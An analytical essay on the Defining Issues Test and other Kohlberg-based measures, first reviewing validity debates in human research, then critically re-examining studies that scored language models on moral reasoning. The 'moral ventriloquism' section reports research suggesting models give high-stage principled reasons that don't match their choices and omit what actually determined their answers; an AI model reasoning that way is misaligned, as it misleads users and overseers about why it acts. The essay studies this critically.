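In 1991 the psychologist David Lykken wondered how many of the findings about Kohlberg's stages would still hold if researchers accounted for verbal intelligence. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) tried to find out in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* They gave the DIT to two groups of adolescents in the top 0.5 percent of intellectual ability. They scored higher than both average children their age and college freshmen four or five years older.

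Kohlberg thought people develop through experience of other points of view, and the gifted adolescents had had less time than the freshmen to gain it. Of the psychological traits the researchers examined, only verbal ability seemed to explain the adolescents' advantage, and the study didn't confirm that the DIT measures anything distinct from verbal ability.

Verbal ability could help with the DIT's cryptic items. For example, the long words in an item about the basis of social cooperation can keep a weaker reader from seeing its point. Rest and colleagues say that respondents need at least the reading level of a twelve-year-old.

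In reply, Thoma and others in Rest's group reviewed more than 20 studies. They concluded that DIT scores still show the expected patterns, including a response to moral education and links with behaviour, after researchers control for verbal ability or general intelligence. Verbal ability alone seems especially unlikely to explain the results of the teaching studies, since discussing dilemmas probably does little to improve vocabulary. But Derryberry, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores*, still described the findings on the DIT and intelligence as mixed.

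Both sides could be right about the gifted adolescents. Bright children may develop early, because they read more and notice more ways a simple rule can fail. Rest's group expected scores to rise with cognitive capacity, so a correlation with verbal ability doesn't refute them. But Sanders and colleagues showed that people with little experience of adult life can score high, and that anyone crediting the score to moral development first has to rule out skill with language.

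### Recognising an argument and producing one

Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, explain why postconventional thinking is so much more common on the DIT than in Kohlberg's interview. They think the two methods measure opposite ends of the same understanding, from what people grasp without being able to say it to what they can explain. To do well in the interview, people have to explain themselves logically and coherently, which is easier to learn from training in moral philosophy than from everyday life. The DIT supplies the wording, so people only have to recognize the point. Narvaez and Bock compare people who understand more than they can explain to a world-class athlete who is a hopeless coach. They also argue that most of our decisions are automatic, so a test of unspoken understanding comes closer to measuring what guides people in practice.

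Rest's group had supported the same view by citing research on unconscious thinking. In one experiment, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people irregular polygons too briefly for them to notice. Later the participants couldn't tell which polygons they had seen, but they liked those better than new ones and couldn't say why. Rest's group took this to show that people can't always explain their own judgments. It also shows that people can come to prefer something merely because they have seen it before, even when there is nothing about it to understand.

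On any test in which people choose among ready-made phrases, someone who has often heard serious people talk about rights and social contracts may rank phrases about them highly because they sound familiar and serious. The nonsense items in the Defining Issues Test (DIT) catch respondents who are impressed by any grand phrase, but they wouldn't catch someone who prefers only the familiar ones.

The correlations with moral comprehension suggest that this isn't the usual explanation in people. Respondents who rank postconventional items highly are generally also better at understanding, remembering and reconstructing postconventional arguments. Preference and understanding tend to grow together in the people researchers have tested, but the test's design doesn't guarantee this, and it might not hold for a respondent with an unusual history.

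### From judgment to conduct

A measure of moral reasoning would be much less interesting if moral reasoning made no difference to how people behave. Of the 47 results in the table, 32 are significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two or three at the usual threshold. This count doesn't measure how strong the links between moral reasoning and behavior are.

The classic review of how moral reasoning relates to conduct is Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), which covered more than 70 studies, many of them using Kohlberg's interview. Blasi found that the two were related, but more clearly in some areas than in others. Delinquents tended to reason at lower stages than other young people. The evidence that people at higher stages are more honest and more altruistic was somewhat weaker. He found little sign that postconventional people are better at resisting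 pressure to conform when they have to act, though one might have expected them to be.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, broadly support a link between moral reasoning and conduct. *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents* (Stams, Brugman and colleagues, 2006) combined 50 studies and found that delinquents scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than others of their age. The difference was larger in studies where participants had to produce reasons than in those where they only had to recognise them. *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) also found that people with more developed reasoning tended to behave better. These findings don't establish that the reasoning caused the conduct, because something else, such as growing up in a chaotic home, could affect both.

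Rest held that acting morally takes more than judgment. A person also has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, care more about doing right than about competing goals, and have the persistence to carry it through. Rest and colleagues add that abstract ideas about society may not settle a particular case. A doctor deciding what to tell a patient is more likely to think about informed consent than about the basis of social cooperation. These points are sensible, and they would explain why the link between judgment and conduct is modest. They also make the theory harder to refute, because a high scorer's bad behavior can always be blamed on a failure at one of the other steps.

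Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton made a more sweeping criticism in *Toward a More Pragmatic Approach to Morality* (2005). They argued that people use moral judgments in everyday life for practical ends, such as justifying what they want, winning others over or looking good, and that they reason differently depending on what is at stake. In their own research, people reasoned at lower stages about driving home after drinking than about Kohlberg's dilemmas, in which they had no personal stake.

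John Gibbs, a former collaborator of Kohlberg's, replied in 2006 that giving up the developmental theory would be a net loss, because it explains how people grow out of superficial moral judgments and the pragmatic account doesn't. The criticism also weakens the DIT less than it weakens Kohlberg's theory, because Rest's group already expected people to mix several kinds of reasoning. Still, Krebs and Denton's findings mean that a questionnaire about strangers' problems shows how well people can reason when they have nothing to lose, but is less informative about how they will reason when they have something at stake.

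### Whether reasons come first

All of this assumes that people's reasons influence their verdicts. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued instead that moral verdicts usually come from quick, automatic intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them, more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge weighing a case. He allowed that reasoning sometimes changes a verdict, mostly when people argue with one another.

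Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and using contraception. Most participants said this was wrong. When the interviewer pointed out that the story had ruled out the harms they mentioned, many admitted they couldn't explain their verdict but stuck to it. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. If it is typical, a moral reasoning test measures how well people find justifications, or which ones they prefer, rather than how they reach a verdict. Respondents to the Defining Issues Test (DIT) even give their verdict on each dilemma before they see the twelve considerations they are asked to rate.

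Part of the reply is that the incest story isn't typical. Participants had much less trouble giving reasons when Haidt's group asked them about Heinz. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many people didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm, so they did have a reason, even though the interviewer had told them it didn't count.

Others accept that moral judgment is often automatic but deny that this makes it unreasoned. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argue in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003) that earlier thinking can shape later intuitions. For example, someone who reflects on the treatment of animals may eventually find meat disgusting. Narvaez and Bock likewise expect people to apply their moral schemas quickly and without noticing, which they see as a reason to prefer the DIT to the interview. Their argument works if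 the schema that draws someone to an item also led to their verdict. The DIT alone can't show this, since a person could judge by gut feeling and still recognise a good argument.

### Respondents who have read a great deal

Some of these explanations would apply to any respondent that had read enough moral and political argument. It could answer as a radical would because it would know what radicals write. It would have no trouble with cryptic items, and it might favour phrases about rights and social cooperation because it had so often seen them presented as important. Each of these would raise the P-score without the slow reorganisation of thinking that Kohlberg described.

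Haidt's objection partly applies to language models, because a respondent could learn from reading to give a respectable reason for any verdict, whether or not the verdict began as a gut feeling. Krebs and Denton's account fits only respondents with interests of their own to protect. Blasi and the later reviewers studied people who had learned about morality partly by living with others and facing the consequences of their actions. If a respondent had only read about such experiences, researchers would need new evidence to link its scores to its behaviour.

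## Scores of language models on the ranking and rating tests

The claim that language models reason about morality as well as graduate students goes back to a workshop paper by Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*. They gave the DIT to seven models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got an average P-score of 55.68, within the range of 53 to 63 that is the rule of thumb for graduate students. GPT-4 is an old model now, but people still cite the result. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* lists it among findings that suggest substantial moral competence if taken at face value.

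Other researchers have since tested newer chatbots and used the DIT-2, the short bDIT and the Moral Competence Test. Most scores look respectable by human standards, but they depend a good deal on which dilemmas the researchers chose and how they asked the questions, as the 2023 data already show.

### The graduate-student result

Tanmay and colleagues bought the original test from the University of Alabama and used five of its six dilemmas. They dropped the sixth, about a doctor who could give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller, because most of the models wouldn't answer it, presumably because of content filters. They then wrote four dilemmas of their own, partly to cover more cultures and partly to have some stories that the models couldn't have met in training:

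- Timmy, a software engineer, finds a dangerous bug two hours before he is due to officiate at his best friend's wedding.
- Rajesh, a teacher who eats meat, can rent a house in a strictly vegetarian neighbourhood if he keeps his diet secret.
- Monica did most of the work on a research project, and her friend Aisha, who fell ill, asks to be first author.
- Auroria, an imaginary country, must decide whether to share its clean energy technology with a hostile neighbour.

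Each author wrote one story and its twelve statements. Every author then separately assigned the statements to Kohlberg's stages, and they rewrote any statement they couldn't agree on. They report no human scores for the new dilemmas.

The researchers gave each model a story and its statements, then asked for a verdict, a rating of each statement and the four most important statements in order. They set the models to always give the most probable next word rather than pick partly at random. They varied the prompt instead, using eight orderings of the statements and all six orderings of the three possible verdicts (for, against and "can't decide"), which made 48 versions of each dilemma.

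GPT-3, the oldest model, averaged 29.84, just under the 30.56 that random ranking would give on these nine dilemmas. The other five fell between GPT-3 and GPT-4, at about the level of college students or average adults. One of them, Google's PaLM-2, gave no answer to the dilemma about an escaped prisoner, so the researchers also compared all seven on the remaining eight:

| Model | Average P-score on eight dilemmas |
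|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.81 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 56.44 |
| Llama2-Chat | 52.85 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.24 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 51.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.48 |
| GPT-3 | 31.20 |

GPT-4 is the only model that scores in the graduate range across nine dilemmas. Across eight, the first public version of ChatGPT does too, and three other models score within two points of the range. Removing one dilemma hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it can change which human group a model is matched to.

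All the models did badly on the prisoner's story and on the Webster dilemma, in which an employer must decide whether to hire a member of a minority in a prejudiced community. The models all agreed that he should hire the applicant, but Khandelwal and colleagues found in their follow-up study that the considerations the models ranked highest for Webster mostly belonged to the personal-interests schema. On the prisoner's story, the models favoured items about law and order. A model can evidently choose the enlightened answer and still rank less developed reasons first, a difference the DIT was designed to detect.

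### Choosing by position

GPT-3 couldn't follow the full prompt. Tanmay and colleagues found by trial and error that it responded to a shorter one that asked only for the verdict and the top four statements. Even then, it often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content.

This habit explains the score because the researchers kept shuffling the statements. Postconventional items appeared in those four positions about as often as in any others, so a model that always picks those positions will score close to chance. Without the shuffling, it would have got the same score on a dilemma every time, and that score could have been very high. For example, if a dilemma's postconventional items were numbers 1, 3 and 5, a model that ranked positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 in that order would score 90, the maximum for a dilemma with three such items.

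Tanmay and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 is incapable of moral reasoning. That may be true, but its answers are poor evidence for it, because the model picked them by position rather than content. On the human scale, its score of 29.84 would put GPT-3 level with pupils in the last years of high school, which is clearly wrong.

The later models followed the instructions and scored well above chance, but their answers varied considerably between versions of a dilemma that had the same content. The July 2023 version of ChatGPT gave especially inconsistent answers. It favoured no verdict except on the Webster dilemma, yet its P-score was that of an ordinary adult. Rest's group thought that the considerations people rank highest reflect the thinking behind their decisions. It is hard to see how that could apply where the model reached no stable decision.

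### What the average hides

The main 2023 result is an average over nine dilemmas, but people have taken only five of them. Khandelwal and colleagues report three of the models' scores on each dilemma. Their overall English score for GPT-4 is also 55.68, so these appear to be the original results in more detail.

| Dilemma | Chance | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 25.0 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 64.0 |
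| Student protest | 33.3 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Newspaper | 25.0 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 87.1 |
| Webster | 33.3 | 22.1 | 28.1 | 39.8 |
| Prisoner | 25.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 30.7 |
| **Average of the five originals** | 28.3 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 55.6 |
| Timmy | 33.3 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Rajesh | 33.3 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 41.2 |
| Monica | 33.3 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Auroria | 33.3 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| **Average of the four new ones** | 33.3 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 55.8 |

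The averages in bold are calculated from the published figures. Tanmay and colleagues write that no model beat chance on two of the nine dilemmas, Webster and Prisoner, but GPT-4 scored about six points above chance on both. Perhaps they thought these margins too small to count.

ChatGPT's overall score of 48.1 combines two very different results. It averages 39.6 on the dilemmas that people have also taken, just below the usual range for college students and average adults (40 to 46), and 58.7 on the new ones, in the middle of the graduate range. The new dilemmas have a higher chance level, but that accounts for only 5 of the 19 points between the two averages. Llama2-Chat has an even bigger gap. Human norms apply only to the original dilemmas, so both chatbots can fairly be described as scoring slightly below the average adult, assuming that the missing doctor's story wouldn't have changed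 their scores much.

GPT-4 passes this check, scoring about 56 on each set. But its average on the originals depends heavily on the Newspaper dilemma, about a principal who might stop a controversial student paper. GPT-4 scored 87.1 out of a possible 90 on that dilemma, and without it the average would be 47.7. Its scores on the nine dilemmas have a standard deviation of about 17. If one treats the nine as a sample of the dilemmas the researchers might have used, a different nine would typically have moved the average by about six points, and a drop of three is enough to take GPT-4 out of the graduate range.

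The wording of the new dilemmas may be part of the reason they were so much easier for two of the three models. The new statements are much more explicit than Rest's cryptic items. Timmy's list includes two that begin by asking whether he should act according to "his conscience and moral values", and in others he might get a bonus, impress his colleagues or receive gifts at the wedding. The published lists don't mark which statements count as postconventional, but it is easy to guess which of these sound principled. A model that favours principled-sounding phrases would do better here than on Rest's items, even if it understood the dilemmas no better.

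### Had the models memorised the test?

If a model's training text included the DIT, or enough discussion of it, a high score might show only that the model could reproduce what others had written about the right answers. This was one reason for writing new dilemmas. ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat did much worse on the old stories than on the new ones, which is the opposite of what memorisation should produce, though this may not settle the question.

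GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than ChatGPT on the original five dilemmas, but on the four new ones it scored 3 points lower than ChatGPT and 6 points lower than Llama2-Chat. Its entire lead over the two chatbots therefore comes from the dilemmas that existed before the study, including Heinz, the most widely discussed. Memorisation would explain this pattern, since a larger model trained on more text would probably have absorbed more of the literature on Kohlberg. An ordinary improvement in handling cryptic items would also explain it, since the new dilemmas have few of them. GPT-4's deficit on the new set also comes from one dilemma, Rajesh's. Four dilemmas are too few to decide between these explanations, particularly when nobody has calibrated them against the old ones by giving both sets to people.

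A model could score higher on the DIT if it had memorised relevant material. The test's dilemmas and items are behind a paywall, and Khandelwal and colleagues couldn't reprint them. The form doesn't include the scoring key, so a model couldn't learn from the questionnaire alone which items earn points. Textbook discussions of the Heinz dilemma would be more useful, because they explain which considerations count as advanced. Han (2023), who tested ChatGPT, assumed that its training text was general and not specifically about moral philosophy or psychology. General text could still include discussions of Kohlberg, since there are many on the open web.

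The problem is probably worse for newer models. Rest and colleagues published the DIT-2's famine dilemma with all twelve items in 1999. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, prints 16 scenarios it started from in an appendix that also describes Kohlberg's interview, the DIT and the MCT. The four new dilemmas and their statements have been public since 2023, so they can't serve as unseen material for any model trained after that.

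### One trial on the short form

In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT in spring 2023 with the bDIT, which uses the Heinz, newspaper and prisoner stories. For each story, the respondent gives a verdict and then answers eight questions about the most important reason for it. Each question has three options, one from each of Rest's three schemas. The P-score is the percentage of the 24 questions on which the respondent picks the postconventional option.

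ChatGPT scored 45.83, or 11 out of 24 questions. Han compared this with the scores of 1,596 undergraduates, whose median was 50, or 12 out of 24. ChatGPT's score was at the 40th percentile, and Han cautiously suggested that its moral reasoning might be comparable to the undergraduates'.

This was a single trial, and the result is close to chance. With three options per question, someone guessing at random would average 8 out of 24 and score 11 or more about one time in seven. So the trial can't show that ChatGPT did better than chance, let alone how it ranks against the students.

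ChatGPT had told Han that a neighbour should report the escaped prisoner, and gave law-and-order reasons. Han then asked it to read Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which psychologists treat as a model of postconventional reasoning, and to extract its moral lessons. When he asked about the prisoner again and told it to consider those lessons, ChatGPT reversed its answer and gave postconventional reasons.

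Han saw this as evidence that a model can learn from a moral text and apply the lesson elsewhere. The model did connect two subjects that have little in common on the surface. But Han had told it to use the lessons, so the reversal may be only compliance, much as Emler's conservative students scored higher when asked to answer as radicals. The experiment also shows a difficulty in scoring models. A few paragraphs of earlier conversation can move an answer from one schema to another, and there is no obvious reason to count the answer given without them as the model's real level.

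### Stage or side

The Moral Competence Test measures whether a respondent rates arguments by their quality, even when they support the other side. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024), Rashid, Skelly and colleagues gave the test to two versions of ChatGPT between May and July 2023. They ran it 50 times on each version and asked for a rating from −4 to +4 after each argument. They discarded incomplete responses and generated new ones.

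| | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average C-score | 19.3 | 29.0 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Average rating of Stage 6 arguments | 1.76 | 2.33 |
| Average rating of Stage 2 arguments | −0.75 | −0.56 |

Both versions rated Stage 6 arguments highest and Stage 2 arguments lowest. The difference between their C-scores is far too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. Random ratings would produce an average C-score of about 22. Version 4 scored clearly above that, but version 3.5 scored too close to it to distinguish from random ratings with 50 runs.

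Rashid and colleagues describe both scores as "medium" competence, which covers scores from 10 to 29 on the scale they use. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* divides Lind's categories more finely, with 10 to 19.9 as low and 20 to 29.9 as sufficient. By those categories, ChatGPT 3.5 scores just below the level Lind thought desirable for living in a free society without external control. ChatGPT 4's score is a little higher than the 26.6 that Zielina and colleagues found in Czech medical students.

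In the story about two workers who break the law to deal with a problem at their company, both versions of ChatGPT preferred the arguments against the workers. Version 4's published ratings averaged 0.7 for arguments on the workers' side and 2.9 for arguments against them. When Lind's method is applied to its average ratings for the twelve arguments, the stage of an argument explains about 31 percent of the variation and the side it takes about 63 percent. For version 3.5, the figures are 54 percent for stage and 19 percent for side. So on this story version 4, which has the higher overall score, mostly rated arguments by whether they supported its own verdict, which is the tendency the test was designed to detect. It can still score higher overall because the full C-score also depends on the doctor's story and on how much the ratings vary within each run, but that higher score doesn't show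 that it is generally fair to opposing arguments.

Rashid and colleagues acknowledge two other problems. They don't know whether the test's dilemmas were in the training data, and Lind designed the test to compare groups of people, not to test one participant repeatedly.

### Newer chatbots on the DIT-2

*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, a preprint from 2025, covers seven chatbots and has the widest spread of scores:

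| Chatbot | P-score | N2 score | Educational leaders' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.1 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.3 | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 58 | 52.1 | 0.86 |
| Grok | 48 | 48.0 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44 | 55.1 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44 | 46.5 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.2 | 0.32 |

The last column comes from an Intermediate Concepts Measure, a kind of test that researchers can write for a profession, in this case running schools. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the Intermediate Concepts Measures (ICM)* places intermediate concepts between the basic moral schemas and the specific norms of a setting. The chatbots rank in a similar order on both tests, so the DIT-2 scores aren't peculiar to its five stories. The agreement could reflect moral understanding that carries over to a profession, or it could equally reflect a general ability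 to do well on tests.

The preprint gives an unusually low range for the typical P-score of graduate-level participants, 38.5 to 42.3, compared with the 53 to 63 that Tanmay and colleagues used. ChatGPT-4's score of 44 is above the preprint's range for graduate students, but it is only an average adult's score by the standard Tanmay and colleagues used. The claim that a model "matches graduate students" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which range was used.

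All seven P-scores are even whole numbers. A single run of a five-dilemma test can only produce even numbers, because the P-score is the average of five dilemma scores that are each a multiple of 10. Averages over several runs would usually include odd numbers or fractions, so the preprint probably reports one run per chatbot.

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, ran the DIT-2 ten times on each of four chatbots in the last week of August 2025. For each story, they asked for the verdict, the ratings and the ranking in separate prompts, and collected 600 responses.

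| Chatbot | Personal interests | Maintaining norms | P-score | N2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

Every run of every chatbot fell into Type 7, the "postconventional, consolidated" profile of respondents who clearly prefer the postconventional schema. The first three scores in each row add up to 100, so unless Han and Chua rescaled them, no chatbot ever ranked a nonsense item in its top four. In that case, none was choosing phrases merely because they sounded grand.

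In the results, they write that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher on the personal interests schema than both Claude models, but in their table it has the lowest score of the four models, 5.8 points below Claude 4 and 7.6 below Claude 4.1. They also put it last elsewhere in the same section, so "higher" is almost certainly a slip for "lower", and ChatGPT 5's answers gave the least weight to personal interests.

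Newer models didn't always score higher than older ones in the same family. ChatGPT 5 beat ChatGPT 4o by 4.4 points, but Claude 4.1 was 5.4 points below Claude 4. Han and Chua suggest that frequent alignment adjustments may have lowered Claude 4.1's score and that ChatGPT 5 benefited from a refined architecture and more training data, but their experiment didn't test either explanation.

### Ten runs are not ten respondents

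Han and Chua compared the chatbots using standard significance tests and found many significant differences. In a study of people, such a test treats each score as coming from a different person, and the result supports a conclusion about the group they came from. Ten runs of Claude 4 are more like one person taking the same test ten times. A significant difference between two chatbots therefore means that the gap would probably appear again if someone repeated the same questions in the same way, but it doesn't show that the gap would appear with five other stories.

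The P-score had a standard deviation of between 1.1 and 2.9 across runs of one chatbot, compared with around 13 or 14 among college seniors or graduate students. Because runs of one chatbot vary so much less than different students do, it makes little sense to ask how many of the ten "respondents" reached the graduate range.

A small spread doesn't prove that a measurement is reliable. Han and Chua used the same prompts in every run, apparently with the items in the same order, so a chatbot that favoured certain positions would do so every time and its results would look consistent. GPT-3, which favoured positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, might have had the most consistent results of all. The 48 versions in Tanmay and colleagues' study also come from one respondent per model, but shuffling the items makes a preference for certain positions visible as variation.

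ChatGPT 4o appears in both DIT-2 studies, so it provides a rough check on their scores. Its P-score was 44 in the preprint and 59.4 in Han and Chua's study. The 15-point difference is more than twice the largest gap among Han and Chua's four chatbots. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, and the researchers may have worded their prompts differently. The model's N2 scores, 55.1 and 57.9, are much closer. N2 also uses the item ratings, so it may be less sensitive to small changes in the top-four ranking, but one model is not enough to establish that.

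### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a DIT, bDIT, DIT-2 or MCT score for a model released in 2026. The most recent models with such a score are ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.1, both from August 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of AI systems, lists several leading models released since then, including GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June. Claude 4.1's result is a reason not to assume that each new version scores higher than the last.

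Researchers have tested recent models with other instruments. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark of ethically charged requests, some of which would break a deontological principle (a moral rule that holds whatever the consequences). Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of those. Of the leading models, Grok 4.2 judged most readily by consequences. The benchmark records whether a model does what a user asks, so it measures something closer to conduct than a ranking of considerations does, but its results don't translate into Kohlberg's stages.

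*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models rank seven moral principles consistently. Models chose between short scenarios, each describing a violation of one principle, and their choices were checked for transitivity. For example, a model that treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disobedience, should also treat cruelty as worse than disobedience. Only GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came close to a consistent order, but it didn't keep the same order across all the sets of scenarios.

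The DIT can't detect this kind of inconsistency. The model gives a single list of four items per dilemma, and a list always looks like an order of priorities, even if the model would have reversed the items when shown them in pairs.

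## Studies that sort models' written answers into stages

In the DIT and the MCT, respondents judge reasons that someone else has written. Several newer studies let the model argue in its own words and then place the argument at one of Kohlberg's stages, which is closer to what Kohlberg did. People find it harder to produce such reasoning than to recognise it, but the reverse may be true of language models, since they are trained to produce text.

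Scoring is the difficult part. *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network Differentiates Moral Cognitions*, a brain-imaging study, shows what Kohlberg's own method requires. Each subject had two interviews, with three dilemmas in each. Two scorers with established expertise scored the interviews blind, using Colby and Kohlberg's manual and a scale from 1 to 5 in half stages. Their reliability was 0.86 for one interview and 0.88 for the other.

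Nobody with this training seems to have scored a language model's answers. Researchers have instead asked models to place themselves in a stage, given experts a short guide to score with, or used another language model as the judge.

### Models that place themselves

In the six-model version of *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked each model to estimate what percentage of its difficult moral decisions fell at each of Kohlberg's stages, and then to do the same for humanity. They didn't use a judge. A chatbot has no record of its past decisions to consult, so these percentages can only reflect how it describes itself. In Kohlberg's interview, a person's claim to reason mostly at Stage 6 wouldn't count toward their score.

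The researchers also gave the models dilemmas. They asked for an analysis first, then pressed for a clear choice if a model declined to endorse any action, as several initially did. All six eventually justified Heinz's theft, but Neuman and his co-authors recognise that this verdict alone isn't enough to place them at any stage.

### Nine experts and 88 classroom dilemmas

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, came closest to trained human scoring. They prompted 14 models to answer as a teacher facing 88 dilemmas from school life, such as whether to bend a formal rule out of care for a student. Each answer had to include a choice of action and, most importantly, the reasons for it. The models produced 1,232 answers in English and the same number in Chinese. Nine experts, all with doctorates or working towards them in fields such as educational psychology, sorted each answer into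 the preconventional (1 point), conventional (2) or postconventional (3) level, and the majority decided.

The experts agreed well. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.80. But their guide gave only a one-line description and a sample sentence for each stage, and the samples tie the levels to a verdict, since the speaker follows the rule at Stages 3 and 4 and makes an exception or defies the law at Stages 5 and 6. A teacher who kept to a rule because everyone affected had fairly agreed to it would be hard to assign to a stage. Kohlberg rewrote his own manual largely to remove this confusion.

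The English results split the models into two groups. Nine averaged between 2.53 and 2.81, so roughly half to four-fifths of their answers were postconventional, assuming none were preconventional. The other five averaged between 1.97 and 2.00, which means nearly all their answers were conventional. Nothing obvious about the models explains the split. The smallest and largest versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 both scored 1.99, but the version between them scored 2.74. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.97, while two smaller models trained on its output scored 2.53 and 2.75. The gap disappeared in the Chinese results. A difference in how the researchers collected or rated the English answers would explain this pattern at least as well as a difference in moral reasoning.

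Jiang and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, scored significantly higher than the others (p = 0.018). The published averages don't support this. The same test applied to the 14 English scores gives a p-value of about 0.3, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. Their comparison within one model is better evidence. Qwen3-235B averaged 2.81 with its reasoning mode on and 2.68 with it off, a difference of about 11 answers in 88.

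### Thirteen models and three model judges

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the most detailed and most sceptical study of this kind, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor who must decide whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They posed each dilemma in three ways, asking the model to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to respond as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt, or 702 in total.

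Three other models, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, acted as judges. A judge gave each answer a stage, a confidence score and an explanation. The table compares the results with the percentages that Kasat and colleagues consider typical of people.

| Stage | Models' answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
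| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86 percent of the models' answers and about 20 percent of people's. Every model averaged at least 5:

| Mean stage | Models |
|---|---|
| 6.00 | Qwen3-235B (Thinking) |
| 5.67 | Qwen3-80B |
| 5.56 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 5.50 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 5.33 | DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-30B Coder |
| 5.28 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| 5.22 | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B |
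| 5.17 | Ministral 8B |
| 5.00 | Qwen3-32B |

Larger models tended to score higher, but size accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation, and the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The choice of dilemma also made little difference, with averages ranging from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Answers averaged 5.20 with direct questions, 5.48 with step-by-step prompts and 5.61 with the philosopher prompt. Kasat and colleagues conclude that prompting has no significant effect. However, the scores rise in the expected order, and the gap of 0.41 between direct questions and the philosopher prompt is large given that all 13 models fall within one stage of each other.

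The researchers also compared the reasons in each answer with the action the model chose. The two were strongly associated overall, but some models often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B.

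### The argument for moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues think that the models have learned to talk like mature moral reasoners without the reasoning that such talk normally expresses, and they call this moral ventriloquism. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Alignment training rewards answers that mention human rights, universal principles and the prevention of harm. A model could learn to produce this language whenever it meets a moral dilemma, whether or not the principles play any part in its choice.
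2. If models had developed moral reasoning, their answers should vary with size, prompt and dilemma. They should also come to resemble those of human adults, most of whom reason at Stage 4.
3. The answers do none of this. They stay at Stages 5 and 6 almost regardless of the model or the question.
4. In some models the reasons and the choices don't match, which suggests that the reasons didn't produce the choices.

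They add that in earlier experiments by other researchers, models' written reasoning often omitted what had determined their answers. They regard it as directly demonstrated that models use postconventional language, but they treat the claim that no genuine reasoning lies behind it as a hypothesis. Confirming that hypothesis would require looking at what happens inside the models.

That is a fair way to divide the claims. But the second step is doing most of the work, and it's the weakest.

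### Different from people

Scoring like the average adult isn't a sign of sound reasoning. Kohlberg thought Stage 5 was better than Stage 4, so by his standard a population concentrated at Stage 5 would reason better than ours does. Moral philosophers would probably also score very differently from the general public, and nobody would conclude that they were only pretending. The difference between the models' scores and most people's is interesting, but it doesn't show whether the models' reasoning is any good.

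The comparison across sizes has a similar problem, because a small model isn't an earlier version of a large one. To find out whether a model's moral reasoning develops, researchers would have to test the same model repeatedly during training, much as Kohlberg's group interviewed the same boys over twenty years.

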